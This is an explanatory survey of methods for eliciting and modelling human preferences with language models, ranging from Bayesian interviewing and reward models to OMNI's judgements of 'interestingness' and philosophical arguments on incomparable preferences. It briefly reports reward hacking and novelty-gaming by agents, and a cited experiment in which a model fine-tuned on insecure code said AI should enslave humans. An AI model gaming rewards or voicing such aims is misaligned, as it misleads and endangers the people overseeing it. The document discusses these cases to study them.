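The formula needs a set of possible preferences and a probability for each answer, and a language model doesn't supply these reliably on request. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, describe a system called OPEN that divides the work. GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles, such as whether the article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. A separate statistical model then keeps track of how much weight the reader might give to each feature. It assumes that the reader chooses article a over article b with probability

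p = σ(θ·φ(a) − θ·φ(b))

where φ(a) lists the features of a, θ holds the reader's weights, and σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. If the weights of a's features add up to 1.5 and those of b's add up to 0.5, the reader picks a with a probability of about 0.73.

Each question asks the reader to choose between two imaginary articles with two features each. Ten features allow 45 articles, which make 990 possible pairs. The statistical model finds the pair with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 describes it in ordinary English with sample headlines. The reader's choice then updates the weights.

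Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with real readers, 39 to 48 in each condition, who spent five minutes answering questions and then chose between 15 pairs of New York Times articles. OPEN's predictions improved more over the interview than GPT-4's did when it asked its own questions. GPT-4 also did worse than OPEN's statistical model when it made predictions from the answers to OPEN's questions. Readers became much worse at conveying their preferences when they saw each comparison as a coded list of features, without GPT-4's translation.

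Readers also ranked the ten features themselves, but their rankings predicted their choices poorly, and much of OPEN's accuracy came from the exact weights it had learned. This seems to conflict with Dawes, who found that crude weights often do as well as careful ones. A likely explanation is that Dawes knew in advance whether each feature raised or lowered the outcome, whereas an article about politics attracts some readers and puts others off.

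BED-LLM, built by Choudhury and colleagues, uses hypotheses written as text, such as a paragraph describing someone's taste in films, instead of a fixed list of features. A language model writes a varied set of hypotheses and discards any that conflict with the answers so far. It then proposes several questions and estimates how a person who fitted each hypothesis would answer them. The system asks the question with the highest expected information gain and repeats the process. Discarding hypotheses matters because a model's suggestions can contradict earlier answers. In one game, GPT-4o-mini suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after an earlier answer had established that the target was a man.

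The table gives the percentage of Twenty Questions games that GPT-4o won, with 100 targets in each category.

| Category | Asks directly | Reasons, then asks | Chooses from a list of candidate questions by its own judgement | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45 | 62 | 70 | 93 |
| Celebrities | 45 | 63 | 50 | 86 |
| Things | 34 | 49 | 42 | 64 |

Across the models they tested, Choudhury and colleagues report an average gain of 37.4 percentage points over asking directly. The fourth column is the most informative because GPT-4o had good questions to choose from and still did much worse than the calculation at picking the best one.

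Taste in films is vaguer than Twenty Questions, which has a right answer. To test BED-LLM on films, Choudhury and colleagues wrote 200 profiles and had a language model play each person. The questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions before recommending ten films, which the model playing the person rated from 1 to 5. BED-LLM earned higher ratings than asking directly, but the gain was smaller than in the game. It was clearest when different kinds of model played the questioner and the person. As the ice cream example suggests, choosing the question with the least predictable answer did no better than asking directly.

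### Joining an interview to comparisons

An interview can also provide a starting point for another method. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) applies this to renting a home. Someone looking for a flat views a few, signs a lease and doesn't return for years, so the system has to learn a lot from very few answers, rather than from the thousands of clicks available to a music service.

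A language model first asks the person about firm limits, such as the highest rent and the longest journey to work, and about which features matter most. The system turns this into a starting guess about the person's preferences, then improves the guess by showing pairs of flats and asking which is better. It doesn't look for the most informative pair. It looks for the pair whose better flat the person is likely to value most, which makes sense for someone who wants a home and has no use for a complete map of their taste. (The editor with room for one story is in the same position.)

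When the language model assigned a numerical weight to each feature, the starting guess was worse than a standard one that ignored the interview. It worked better to have the model only rank the features. The system then drew the weights at random, with larger ones more likely for highly ranked features and for those that vary a lot between flats. Eichelbeck and colleagues report that this made predictions of which flat a person would prefer 25% more accurate. They also compressed each flat's many features into a shorter description before learning from the comparisons, which raised the final accuracy by 12%. Like OPEN, the system works best when the language model identifies which features might matter and statistical methods determine the exact weights.

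### Training a model to ask

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) train a language model to ask better questions, rather than leaving it unchanged as all the systems above do. They started with 550 everyday requests, such as which wine goes with steak, and had GPT-4 invent 110 people who might make them. For 25,500 combinations of person and request, GPT-4 was given full information about the person and wrote an ideal answer. A smaller model, Mistral-7B, was given only the request and had to question a third model that played the person.

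For each pairing in the training set, Mistral-7B held ten conversations of up to three turns. The researchers kept the conversation that made GPT-4's ideal answer most probable and trained Mistral-7B on the questions in that conversation. After two rounds, the trained model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

Training only on the questions made the model worse at answering, so Andukuri and colleagues also trained it on its own answers. To check how much of the improvement depended on the particular person, they gave the model replies from a different invented person. The ideal answers still became more probable during training, but they stayed much less probable than with the right person's replies. The model had therefore learned, in part, to ask questions that help with almost anyone.

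STaR-GATE, BED-LLM and the housing study all report results from simulated people, which may not hold for real ones. When Li and colleagues repeated their own experiments with GPT-4 playing the participants, the methods that did well with simulated people also tended to do well with real ones on questions about articles and email addresses, but not on the ethics of stealing bread. Simulated interviews may therefore be a fair guide to preferences about topics and formats but a doubtful one to moral judgement, and they might well be doubtful for fiction too.

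### Cases that no collection contains

Active learning can only draw questions from existing cases, and a magazine's past submissions may include nothing like the blog story. If the editors wait for one to arrive, they will have to settle the question when their answer could disappoint a real author.

A language model can invent a case and change one detail at a time. In one interview from the 2023 preprint, GPT-4 described someone who couldn't find work, had a family to feed, and stole from a large corporation that would not notice the loss. The participant replied that stealing to feed a family would probably be fine, but stealing to get back at the corporation would be a problem. GPT-4 had not mentioned revenge. The invented case led the participant to a distinction they might never have put in a written description. A set of real thefts would rarely include two that differed only in motive.

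Siddharth Reddy and colleagues used invented cases for a similar purpose in 2019, before language models were good enough to write them. Their paper, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, is about agents, such as robots, that learn a reward function from human feedback. If people can only comment on what an agent has already done, the agent may have to drive off the road before anyone tells it not to. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, then uses it to generate imagined behaviour. A person rates this behaviour, and the ratings are used to train a reward model before the agent does anything for real.

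ReQueST looks for four kinds of imagined behaviour: what the current reward model scores highest, what it scores lowest, what it is least certain about, and what is least like anything the person has rated. High-scoring behaviour exposes reward hacking early, because if the agent has found a way to score well by doing something useless, the person sees it in a simulation and marks it down. At the magazine, a model could write the story that the assistant's formula would score highest and show it to the editor before any author submits one like it. In tests that included a simple driving game, Reddy and colleagues found that their reward models performed better in new situations than those from earlier methods, though here too a program gave the ratings in place of a person.

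Invented cases can also mislead the model. The housing system generates the flats it asks about, so a person may be comparing two homes that don't exist. That hardly matters if they respond to rent and floor area as they would in a real listing, but it matters more with fiction. If the editor dislikes a story that a model wrote to test her view of ambiguous endings, she may be reacting to the ending or to the prose, and the model could infer the wrong preference. A safer test would be to show her two versions of a story by a human author, with only the last scene changed.

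### Questions nobody thinks to ask

Critics object that a model's questions can cover only the topics it generates. If the editor's taste depends on something else, the interview will miss it, and nothing in the transcript will show that it is missing.

Language models sometimes get stuck on one topic when they interview people. One of Li and colleagues' participants told Mixtral that they loved post-apocalyptic fiction, and its questions were about little else for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral responded by asking whether they had read about how running builds resilience for emergencies. One of Handa and colleagues' participants complained that GPT-4 ignored much of what they said, "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

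The person who sets up the interview can narrow it too. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) instructs one interviewer to ask how users want information presented and to offer simple options, such as a scale from 1 to 5. A user can then say how much detail they want, but not that their complaint was about something else. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) uses simulations to study how a model's preference for some kinds of information shapes an interview over many turns. It lets the interviewer decide which information is worth pursuing and acknowledges that other people might value different things.

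Expected information gain doesn't solve this, because it only compares the hypotheses the model already has. Suppose the tennis reader enjoys satire about tennis, but doesn't follow the circuit or want a better serve. When she says no to the report on the semi-final, the interviewer, which has considered only two kinds of reader, becomes 89% sure that she wants to improve her serve. Choudhury and colleagues found that a model's hypotheses can be very narrow. When they asked a model 200 times for a famous person who fitted two earlier answers, it kept returning to a handful of names, such as Vincent van Gogh.

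Better engineering can help with some of this. Li and colleagues tell the model to cover many topics and not to assume that any answer is complete. BED-LLM generates hypotheses in varied batches, removes duplicates and treats the rest as equally likely. Handa and colleagues use a fixed list of ten features, but suggest that a later version could add more when the existing ones leave it uncertain. Free-text answers also help, because people can raise points that the model did not, as the participant who brought up revenge did. But the model has to take up those points, and Mixtral turned a mention of running into emergency preparation.

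A stronger reply is that the alternative has the same problem. An editor who writes down her criteria on her own also covers only what she thinks of, and Li and colleagues' participants overestimated how much that was. The interviewer only needs to ask about some things she would have missed, and she can still add whatever it misses. Participants did report that the questions raised points they had not considered, more so in the tasks about email addresses and about stealing bread than in the task about articles.

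Having the model predict real choices also reveals the gaps. Before the editor reads next month's stories, the assistant can have the model predict her verdict on each one. After she decides, the assistant can ask her about the ones the model got wrong. She may be able to say what the interview missed. If she can't, a model can still learn from her choices.

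## The case for letting a model judge without stated criteria

The magazine has kept a record of every story the editor has accepted or rejected over the past ten years, including the decisions she could not explain when the assistant asked. People who favour judging without stated criteria think a model can learn her standard from such a record, or from what other people have written about stories, before anyone can write it down.

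Their argument starts from the difference between stating a standard and applying it. In Polanyi's example, people can pick out a face without being able to say how. Programs can now recognise faces too, and their developers trained them on labelled photographs without ever describing the faces. If the editor's feeling for a steady voice affects which stories she accepts, her choices carry information about that feeling whether or not she can describe it. A rubric keeps only the part she can put into words. Spangher and colleagues found that trained models predict choices better than written criteria do, which is what one would expect if the part she can't put into words matters.

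A developer can train a preference model on an editor's recorded choices, or can ask a language model which option is better without any such record. The language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but its standard then comes from other people's writing and may not match the editor's.

### Learning a score from choices

Most preference models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score r, and the probability that a person chooses option a over option b is

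P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

OPEN, the interviewing system that asked about news articles, used the same formula with ten named features, but a preference model for text usually has none. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a neural network called an encoder turns each option into 4,096 numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Nobody chose what the numbers should measure, and most of them have no obvious meaning.

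Suppose a partly trained model gives Lighthouse a score of 1.2 and Ferry a score of 0.8. The gap is 0.4, so the model gives Lighthouse a 60% chance of being the editor's pick. She does pick it, and training adjusts the weights to make that choice more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so the penalty here is 0.51. If she had picked Ferry, the penalty would have been 0.91, and training would have pushed the two scores 1.5 times as hard in the other direction. After many more comparisons, the scores might be 2.0 and 0.5, which would give Lighthouse an 82% chance and reduce the penalty for that choice to 0.20.

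The lookup table that counted how many stories each one beats could show only their order. With these scores, the gap between two stories also sets the odds that the editor prefers one to the other, so a gap of 0.4 always means odds of about three to two. Adding ten to every score leaves those odds unchanged. The formula also allows for some inconsistency in the editor's choices. At a gap of 0.4, it predicts that she will pick Ferry, the lower-scoring story, four times in ten. The model can also score new stories.

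That last property makes the score usable as a reward, so training can run as it does with a rubric, with the learned score replacing the weighted criteria. When the choices come from people, developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced its modern form in 2017. Their examples included a simulated robot's backflip, which is very hard to specify even though people can easily recognise one.

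### Finding out which difference mattered

A choice reveals which option someone preferred but not why. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Anyone hearing this would guess that she wanted small classes or a liberal arts education, not that she chose Brown because it comes earlier in the alphabet. A Bradley–Terry model has no built-in knowledge of which reasons are likely, so it treats every difference between the two options as an equally plausible reason. With 20 choices and 4,096 weights, a huge range of weightings will fit the choices perfectly but give different predictions for the next one. If most of the stories that the editor accepted last year happened to be set at sea, the model may learn to favor stories set at sea.

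Wojtowicz and colleagues noticed that language models do show this common sense when they explain choices in words. Their method builds it into the preference model. A language model reads pairs of options, such as two films, and writes reasons for choosing each. It then condenses the reasons into ten dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. For films, one dimension is emotional depth, with *Meet the Spartans* at the low end and *The Color Purple* at the high end. A judge model compares options on each dimension, and the researchers find the direction in the encoder's 4,096 numbers that best reproduces those comparisons. Learning a person's taste then requires finding ten weights, one for each named dimension.

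Because the weights have names, people can edit them. In two preregistered studies, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films, each participant made 20 choices. Some participants saw three inferences after every choice, for example that they loved emotionally deep films. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could move it along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the model's accuracy on choices it had not been trained on.

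| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| People also keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| People also re-grade inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because random directions are a weak baseline. The ten directions along which the options vary most, found with a standard statistical technique, did as well as the named dimensions on films and somewhat worse on dilemmas. Still, these comparisons mean that making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. The edits helped most after the first few choices, when the model had little other information.

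The −0.7 for films is not statistically different from zero, but participants in that group clearly preferred the summaries of their taste that included their edits, and rated the resulting predictions as more accurate. People can therefore like a summary of their preferences that predicts their choices no better than the one it replaced. The named dimensions also captured only about 15% to 17% of the variation among dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% among answers written by language models, where developers most often use preference models.

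### A judge for each reader

A preference model trained on everyone's choices learns an average taste, which is not the editor's. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that adapts to each user and situation, since the same person may want short answers while driving and expressive ones in a casual chat. The model reads a sample of the user's past choices and any stated preferences, then writes a short description of the person. It uses this description to derive a weighted rubric for the request, and scores the candidate answers against that rubric.

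P-GenRM is thus partly a written-criteria method, but the model, rather than a person, writes the criteria, and it writes new ones for each case. Its training has three stages. The model first imitates good examples of the whole procedure written by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for scoring the user's chosen answer above the rejected one and, with half the weight, for reasoning that covers the user's stated preferences. The last stage adds more and more of the hardest comparisons.

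The researchers tested it on two sets of real people's choices between chatbot answers. The table gives the percentage of choices each judge predicted correctly; guessing would get 50. Every judge except o3 is built on the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Judge | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, told nothing about the user | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Small model, shown the user's past choices | 58.5 | 56.2 |
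| o3, told nothing about the user | 64.5 | 56.3 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, averaging many scores | 75.9 | 68.1 |

The Bradley–Terry model learned from all the users' pooled choices and had no information about the individual, but it beat o3, a much stronger model that had no training on these choices. That is good evidence that training on choices works better than simply prompting a model, at least for this kind of question. P-GenRM beat the Bradley–Terry model by about five points on one collection and two on the other. The standard errors on Chatbot Arena are close to two points, so smaller gaps there could be due to chance.

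For the last row, P-GenRM wrote 16 rubrics for the user and averaged the scores, then added the average of eight scores based on users with similar tastes. Those eight scores alone reached only 66.9% and 57.7%, so other people's preferences were useful mainly as a supplement to the user's own.

P-GenRM's training rewards a rubric mainly for picking the right answer, which a rubric can do with criteria the user would not recognise. Its rubrics therefore shouldn't be read as the user's reasons for choosing. In a version without the final training stage, removing the reward for covering the user's stated preferences lowered accuracy by only about one point on each collection.

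### Asking a model that already knows

The magazine might have no usable record, for example because it is starting a poetry page and has never published a poem. A developer can then skip the training and have a language model judge the poems. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to use such judgments as rewards. A user described an objective in words or gave a few examples of it, and GPT-3 judged whether the behaviour of an agent (a program that acts in a game or simulated world) fitted that objective. That judgment became the agent's reward.

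They tried this on three tasks. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, and GPT-3 had to work out from a few examples which offers the user would want refused. In simple two-player games, it had to apply, without examples, well-known ideas such as Pareto optimality (no player can do better without another doing worse). In a longer negotiation game, it rewarded agents for bargaining in a style the user chose.

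Kwon and colleagues could not look up anyone's true reward function, so they constructed one for each task and measured how often GPT-3's rewards agreed with it. Since people could write these reward functions themselves, the experiments mostly test whether a model can save them that work. They provide much less evidence about whether a model can judge what nobody knows how to write down. Later systems gave the language model more to do. Eureka had GPT-4 write whole reward functions as programs, and OMNI went further by letting a model decide what was worth learning.

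### Why formulas for "interesting" fail

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) is a paper on open-ended learning, which aims to build an agent that keeps acquiring new skills indefinitely. Such an agent always has more tasks available than it can practise, so there has to be a way to choose among them. One common method favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, since these are neither too easy nor too hard. Zhang and colleagues point out that this isn't enough, because a household robot could make steady progress forever at laying out the silverware in slightly different arrangements.

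Researchers had tried for years to write a formula for what makes a task interesting. When a formula rewards novelty, an agent can collect the reward by producing endless trivial solutions that differ only on the surface. Formulas that reward some measurable form of curiosity can confine the agent to whatever behaviour scores well on that measure. The OMNI researchers see this as an example of Goodhart's law and doubt that anyone can fix it with a better formula. They compare interestingness to obscenity, about which Justice Potter Stewart wrote "I know it when I see it" in 1964.

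Their alternative relies on how often people write about what they find interesting or boring. A language model that has learned to predict such writing should have picked up much of the distinction, even though nobody has defined it.

### How OMNI chooses a task

OMNI combines a calculation of what the agent can learn with a language model's opinion of what is worth learning. The calculation starts with the agent's success rate on each task, adjusted for how often random actions would succeed. It keeps two running averages of this rate, one that reacts quickly and one that lags behind, and compares them after applying the function

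f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

which stretches out differences between low success rates. If the slow average is 0.1 and the fast one 0.2, f gives 0.50 and 0.69, for a learning progress of 0.19. If they are 0.8 and 0.9, f gives 0.97 and 0.99, for a progress of about 0.015. Early progress on a hard task therefore counts roughly thirteen times as much as the same gain on a task that the agent has nearly mastered. The measure ignores the direction of change, so the agent also returns to skills that it is losing.

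OMNI then uses the language model to sort the tasks. It puts the task with the highest success rate, say "collect wood", on a list of interesting tasks. It then prompts the model to pick out the remaining tasks that are boring for an agent that can already do everything on the list. These might be "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood", which go on a second list. OMNI adds the most successful unsorted task, perhaps "place table", to the interesting list and prompts the model again, repeating this until every task is sorted.

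When the language model labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies that task's sampling weight by 0.001. If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all showed the same learning progress, the agent would spend 86% of its practice on boring tasks without the language model and 0.6% with it. Because the weight is not zero, a task wrongly labeled boring can still come up occasionally.

In the main experiment, GPT-3 received a short prompt describing it as a player in a game who wanted to learn as many different skills as possible. The prompt listed what the agent could do well, and GPT-3 had to answer true or false to whether each other task was interesting. The prompt also included three worked examples. In the first, the agent can already collect wood, and the answers mark collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as uninteresting.

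### The test in Crafter

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues ran this experiment in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which a player needs wood to make a table and a table to make tools. They removed the survival parts and treated the 15 remaining tasks, such as collecting coal and making an iron pickaxe, as interesting. They then added 90 boring tasks, each of which repeated an interesting task several times, and 1,023 tasks so hard that the agent always failed. They compared OMNI with an agent that picked tasks at random and one that used learning progress alone. Each method had ten runs of 100 million steps. An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives the medians.

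| | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Interesting and boring tasks learned, of 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Average success on the interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |

OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks, even though they hardly practised them. An agent that can reliably make one stone pickaxe probably needs little extra practice to make two.

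This is strong evidence about training agents but weaker evidence about taste. The researchers decided in advance which 15 tasks were interesting and created the boring ones by adding numbers to them. The worked examples had already shown GPT-3 that such repeats don't count as interesting. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can filter out planted distractions, which learning progress alone cannot do. Nobody asked people to rate the tasks, so the experiment didn't test whether the model agrees with people about what is interesting.

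The researchers also compared OMNI with a fixed list they call an oracle, which gives the 15 tasks a weight of 1 and all the others 0.001. OMNI did almost exactly as well, which they take as evidence that the model captures what humans find interesting. But the oracle is itself a very short, hand-designed objective, which shows that the preference could be written down in Crafter. The researchers note that this would often be infeasible in more complex worlds.

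OMNI also did better than the alternatives in two other settings. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 possible tasks, its agents learned 8 tasks, compared with 4 using learning progress alone and 1 using random choice. In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 invented the tasks without worked examples and wrote the code to check whether the agent had completed them. Agents learned 13 of GPT-4's tasks, while the two comparison methods, which drew their tasks at random, reached 2 and 0. Most of the random tasks were too hard (one asked the agent to pick up and break an egg, put a potato in the sink and slice the bread), so much of the difference must come from GPT-4 proposing tasks the agent could do.

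### Whether people would have chosen the same

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used language models to judge whether tasks were interesting without stating criteria for "interesting". The models proposed a task, wrote the simulated world and reward function for it, and compared it with the most similar tasks in an archive. Tasks that were not "interestingly new" were discarded. One run produced bridges with moving segments and, after the agent failed on an obstacle course, an easier one with fewer obstacles. The system produced a significantly wider variety of tasks with the checks for interest than without them.

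Faldor and colleagues also counted how many new, solvable and interesting tasks the system had created, and OMNI-EPIC did best on that measure as well. However, the measure relies on a language model to decide what is interesting, so it is not an independent check. They also recruited 50 people, whose assessments matched the system's 72.7% of the time, but these people judged whether the agent had completed its task, not whether the task was worth attempting.

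The approach has spread nonetheless. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) lists several systems that use a model's own sense of what is interesting to decide what to propose next, in AI research and other areas. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) objects that such systems rely on a model's sense of interest without comparing it with what people select, and makes that comparison for mathematics.

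Mathematicians leave a record of the theorems they single out. In Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs, contributors list the main results of each file, curators link certain theorems to lists such as "100 theorems", and the community names some theorems. Gangloff asked a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, to rate how significant working mathematicians would consider each result. He also computed about 15 features, such as the length of the proof and how many earlier results it rests on, and fitted weights to them. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly drawn theorem that people singled out above a randomly drawn one that they did not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

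| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| All features, weighted | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Language model, shown the statement | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Features and language model together | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

OMNI lacked this evidence. A model given no criteria and no training on these choices agrees with mathematicians far more often than chance. It picked out the results that authors stated in their introductions slightly better in papers posted after its release than in older ones, so its performance did not depend on having been trained on the papers.

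The table gives less support to the idea that no formula will work. A weighted sum of simple features matched the model on main results and named theorems, even when the model could also see the proof, and did worse only on curated lists. Gangloff attributes the model's lead there to its knowledge of the canon, the theorems that mathematicians teach and survey. No single feature came close to the weighted sum, which supports the OMNI researchers' complaint about single measures of interest. The features were much weaker for ordinary papers, where the proofs are informal and a program cannot trace what they depend on. On those papers, the statement features had an AUC of 0.53 and the proof features 0.63, compared with 0.67 for the model.

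Gangloff also made the dull alternatives harder to spot than "collect 2 wood". For 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, a language model wrote variants, such as a special case or a weaker version. After he removed the trivial variants, the judge model put the real theorem first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for a random choice. So the judge has some ability to pick out the version worth keeping, but it fails more often than it succeeds. It did worse on definitions, with an AUC of 0.55. The amount of later work that used a definition was a better predictor of its importance, with an AUC of 0.68, but nobody knows that amount when the definition is new. The result on definitions may be more relevant to a research question worth a year's work, because much of the question's value also lies in what it makes possible.

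### The price of an unstated standard

The assistant could see how his formula reached a ranking, but when a preference model ranks Ferry first, he can see only that Ferry's score is higher. The 4,096 or more weights behind that score have no names that he or a rejected author could dispute. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe this as a mismatch of language, since people express preferences in words and models store them as numbers.

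Errors are also harder to detect. If a model has learned to favour stories about the sea, its choices will match the editor's as long as good sea stories keep arriving, and a test on last year's stories will not expose the error. Training on examples can generalise much more strangely than this. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and it then behaved maliciously in conversations unrelated to code, even saying that AI should enslave humans. Those experiments trained the model directly on examples and did not involve a preference model, but in both cases there was no stated rule that would have revealed the problem.

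When a language model judges from its general training, the assistant also can't review everything that shaped how it judges stories, as he could review the choices that went into a preference model. He has no particular reason to think its judgments will match the editor's.

### What defenders reply

Defenders answer that the magazine has always worked like this. Authors accept verdicts the editor can't fully explain because she has a good record, and a model can have a record too. The assistant can withhold a hundred of her past decisions from the model, have it predict them and count the errors. This reply is fair on accuracy but weaker on accountability, because an author can argue with the editor, who may change her mind, and because she has to answer for the magazine. A record also covers only the kinds of story the magazine has already received.

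They add that written criteria can be clear and still wrong, as the assistant's formula was. But in the experiments with rubrics and checklists, training worked better when the judge had criteria. That is a reason to keep criteria when someone can write good ones, though it doesn't settle what to do when nobody can.

Another reply is that developers can make an unstated standard readable after the fact. The named dimensions for films and dilemmas show that this can work without losing accuracy, and P-GenRM's rubrics give users something to object to. But a readable account may not be faithful. People liked summaries of their taste in films even though the summaries predicted their choices no better, so a user's approval of an explanation is poor evidence that it is correct.

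The most practical reply is that people can correct a model without understanding how it works internally. In one version of OMNI's Crafter test, the researchers added reworded versions of existing tasks, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled these boring. That would be sensible advice for a person, but the agent didn't understand English and had to learn each phrase from scratch. OMNI learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 learned using learning progress alone. The researchers then added to the prompt that the agent did not understand language and would see the two phrases as completely different. With no retraining or new formula, OMNI then learned 393 tasks, about as many as the oracle's 389. However, the researchers knew where to look because they could compare OMNI's results with the number of tasks the oracle showed the agent should have learned, and the magazine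 editor has no such benchmark.

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues expect any model that judges what is interesting to develop faults once another system is trained to satisfy it. They propose asking people to rate the model's verdicts and training it further on their answers, as often as necessary. This would combine the two ways of building a judge, by starting with what the model has learned from human writing and correcting it with a particular person's choices. The editor would still not have to state her criteria, but she would have to keep reading and rating the model's verdicts.

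## The case that some preferences have no single score

People who use written criteria, interviews or trained judges to find the editor's ranking assume that she has one, but she may not. Suppose she can't say whether a ghost story or a comic story is better. People who favour the other approaches would look for better words, better questions or more of her past choices. Those who take the fourth position think she may already have given the correct answer, which is that neither story is better and they aren't equally good either. If so, no pair of numbers can describe her view.

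### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that some preferences have no single score comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who considers a choice between life as a lawyer and life as a clarinettist in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). The version below adds a pay rise for illustration.

1. After careful thought, neither career seems better than the other.
2. The same legal career with £500 more a year is better than the original one.
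3. The better-paid legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other.
5. So the two original careers were not equally good.

A single score can't reproduce this pattern. If law and music both score 7, law with the pay rise scores above 7 and ranks above music. If their scores differ, one was already better before the pay rise. A small improvement is enough to break a real tie. Someone who doesn't care which of two £10 notes they get will take whichever one comes with an extra penny.

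Raz takes the pattern as the mark of incomparability, which he calls "incommensurability". He holds that neither career is better and that they are not equal, so a person can choose either without making a mistake.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo with that of Talentlessi, an imaginary painter with very little talent. Mozart is comparable to Talentlessi, because he was clearly more creative. Chang then imagines a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, that leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. She thinks one small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable to every painter in the series, including Michelangelo. But by the small-improvement argument,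 neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they aren't equally creative either. Chang concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". Critics answer that her series resembles the puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, where steps that each look harmless lead to a false conclusion.

Other philosophers reject the argument's third step. John Broome argued in 1997 that such comparisons are vague, much as it is vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On his view, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the better-paid legal career is better than the musical one, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Chang replies that people are happy to settle a borderline case of baldness by tossing a coin, but a coin toss seems the wrong way to choose between careers. It is also possible that one career is better and the person doesn't know which.

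| Reading | Law and music | What a score can do |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparable | No comparison holds between them | No single score fits |
| On a par | Comparable, but neither better nor equal | No single score fits |
| Vague | No definite answer | Many scores fit, each a way of making "better" precise |
| Unknown | One is better, or they are equal | One score fits, but nobody knows it |

The argument doesn't establish which reading is right, but the magazine's assistant may not need that answer. Under the first three readings, a single number for each story implies more than the editor's judgement contains. The last reading is the only one under which more questions would help him find a ranking he already had.

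### Choices that run in circles

The philosophical argument concerns a thoughtful person who declines to rank two options. Psychologists have also found people who rank every pair they are shown, but whose rankings are inconsistent with one another.

Amos Tversky set out to produce circular choices in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). The first of his five gambles offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and each of the others raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The shaded part of a disc showed the chance of winning, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay out. From a group of 18 students, Tversky selected eight who had shown some tendency towards circular choices, and gave them each pair of gambles 20 times over several weeks.

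Most of the eight preferred the bigger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when they compared the two ends of the series. Their rule was to ignore a small difference in odds and choose by the prize. Four small differences add up to a large one, so following the rule consistently gave them circular preferences. An editor who ignores small differences in voice and judges by the ending could also end up with circular preferences.

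Tversky chose his participants because they were likely to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show how common circular preferences are. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that much of the evidence for such preferences also fits people whose ranking is consistent at any given moment but changes over time.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic makes the broader claim that people often work out a preference when asked for it, and that the method of asking affects the result. His main evidence comes from experiments he began with Sarah Lichtenstein. Participants chose between a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a small chance of a large one, and also named the price at which they would sell each. In the 1971 study, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer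 one. The researchers later found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

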